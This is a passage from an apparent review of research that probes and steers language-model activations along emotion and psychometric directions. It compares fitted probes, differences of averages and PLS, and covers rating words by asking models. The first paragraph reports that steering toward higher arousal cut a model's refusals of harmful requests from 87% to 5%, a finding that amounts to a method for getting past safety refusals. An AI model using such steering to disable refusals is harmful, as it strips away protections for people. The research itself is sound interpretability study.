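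Steering also changed how often the model refused requests. Steering towards lower arousal raised refusals from 20% to 86% in one test, and steering towards higher arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering along nine random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of agreement, such as "sure". Steering makes one kind of word more likely than the other, and the rest of the answer follows from the words chosen. If so, steering can change a decision without involving anything like an emotional judgement.

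Automatic scoring is a weakness here, because one of the tools mostly looks up positive and negative words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better design, in which people who don't know the hypothesis rate the valence of steered text. The prompt has no content, so any emotion should come from the steering. Random directions are also a fairly weak comparison, since most of them may have little effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) instead pushes the activations equally far along directions for other concepts, such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow, and checks that these pushes usually have their intended effects.

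### Emotion concepts in Claude

For Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They didn't fit anything to ratings. Their direction for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions, with some adjustment for patterns that also appear in neutral text.

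Sofroniew and colleagues used the human ratings only afterwards. The first principal component of the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Both figures come from the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of people. The researchers don't find this very surprising, because they expect much simpler text models to show the same structure.

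The researchers' steering experiment directly compares how well a direction predicts the model's choices with how much steering along it changes them. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered along each direction while the model processed half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

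Across 35 emotions, the better a direction predicted the model's choices, the more it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. This is the opposite of what Elazar and colleagues found for grammatical properties, and it gives some support for inferring a direction's influence from how well it predicts. But the 35 emotions aren't independent tests. Many of the directions differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so a single direction for pleasantness could produce most of the pattern. The study also doesn't compare the model's choices with people's ratings of the activities.

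The same paper has an example of a misleading held-out score. To test whether the model represents a character's emotion even when the character isn't expressing it, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, against 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues that the held-out dialogues shared.

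### The best predictor can be a poor lever

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits its directions to data from people. It uses ridge regression to predict 272 people's scores on 16 questionnaire scales from a model's activations, then steers along the fitted directions. If the model resembles people, steering along one scale's direction should also change the model's scores on the scales that correlate with it in people. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the pattern of steering effects and the pattern in people was statistically significant but weak, at 0.28. The researchers suggest that noise in the fitted directions may be one reason it was weak.

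| Study | How the researchers found the direction | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Ridge regression on each attention head | Scores from voting records |
| Sun and colleagues | Ridge regression on principal components | The model's or people's ratings of emotion words |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Difference between averages | Nothing; emotion labels only |
| *Tracing Psychometric Inference* | Ridge regression | People's questionnaire scores |

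None of these studies used PLS. The choice of method may matter more for steering than for prediction. In the earlier example of fear and darkness, the best predictor of fear was unit A minus unit B. Steering along that direction would increase A and reduce B, so half the change would be in a unit that responds only to darkness.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures this. It compares 14 directions, ranging from a fitted probe to the plain difference between two classes' average activations, such as true and false statements. At the same level of side effects, the probe steered much more weakly than the difference of averages. The paper explains this with a simple approximation:

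$$\frac{\text{effect of probe}}{\text{effect of difference}}\approx \frac{a_{\text{probe}}}{a_{\text{difference}}}\times\cos\theta$$

Here $a$ is how hard the researchers can push along a direction before the side effects reach a fixed limit, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The cosine of this angle was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe as along the other direction. The probe should therefore have at most about 70% of the other direction's effect (0.46 × 1.5), and possibly only a third. The approximation sometimes underestimates the measured effect, but it reproduces the shape of the results well in all six combinations of concept and model.

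This has an interesting consequence for PLS. When items fall into two classes with $n_1$ and $n_0$ members out of $n$, the weights of the first PLS component are proportional to

$$X^{\top}y=\frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the two classes. The first PLS component is therefore exactly the difference of averages that steered best. In the fear example, its weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, so it leaves B alone. With ratings instead of classes, the weights are each unit's covariance with the ratings, which is the natural extension of the same idea. PLS with one component might thus give a better direction for steering than a lightly penalised ridge regression that predicts more accurately. Adding components would move the coefficients towards those of ordinary regression and probably lose the advantage. This is only a prediction from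 the algebra, and someone would have to test it.

### Reading the activations or asking for a rating

Researchers can get a rating from a language model by asking for it, without a regression. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models nearly the same questions that people had answered in two large studies of English words. They averaged each model's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of taking the single most likely answer. For example, if a model gives a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 7, the rating is 6.4.

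The models' ratings agreed fairly well with people's for valence, arousal and concreteness, but much less well for how strongly people associate a word with each sense. For example, people rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and the smaller Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) report a rank correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings of word familiarity. The correlation rose to 0.9 after they trained the models further on some of the human ratings.

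Asking the model for ratings avoids one of the sceptics' objections, since no researcher has fitted thousands of weights to human ratings. The model's own later layers turn the activations into a number, so the model by definition uses the information that determines its answer. The objection returns if the model is further trained on human ratings. But asking doesn't show which activations produced the answer. It is also more open to contamination, because the published ratings may have been in the model's training data, and for most models outsiders can't check. A model trained on a table of word ratings could repeat them without rating words in anything like the way people do. An image network trained only on objects avoids this problem but can't answer questions.

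Steering can test whether a model's stated rating depends on the direction that a probe finds. *Don't Ask* (2026) does this for models' ratings of their own states, such as interest. Steering along the direction of the probe for the concept being rated moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, but not in the other seven.
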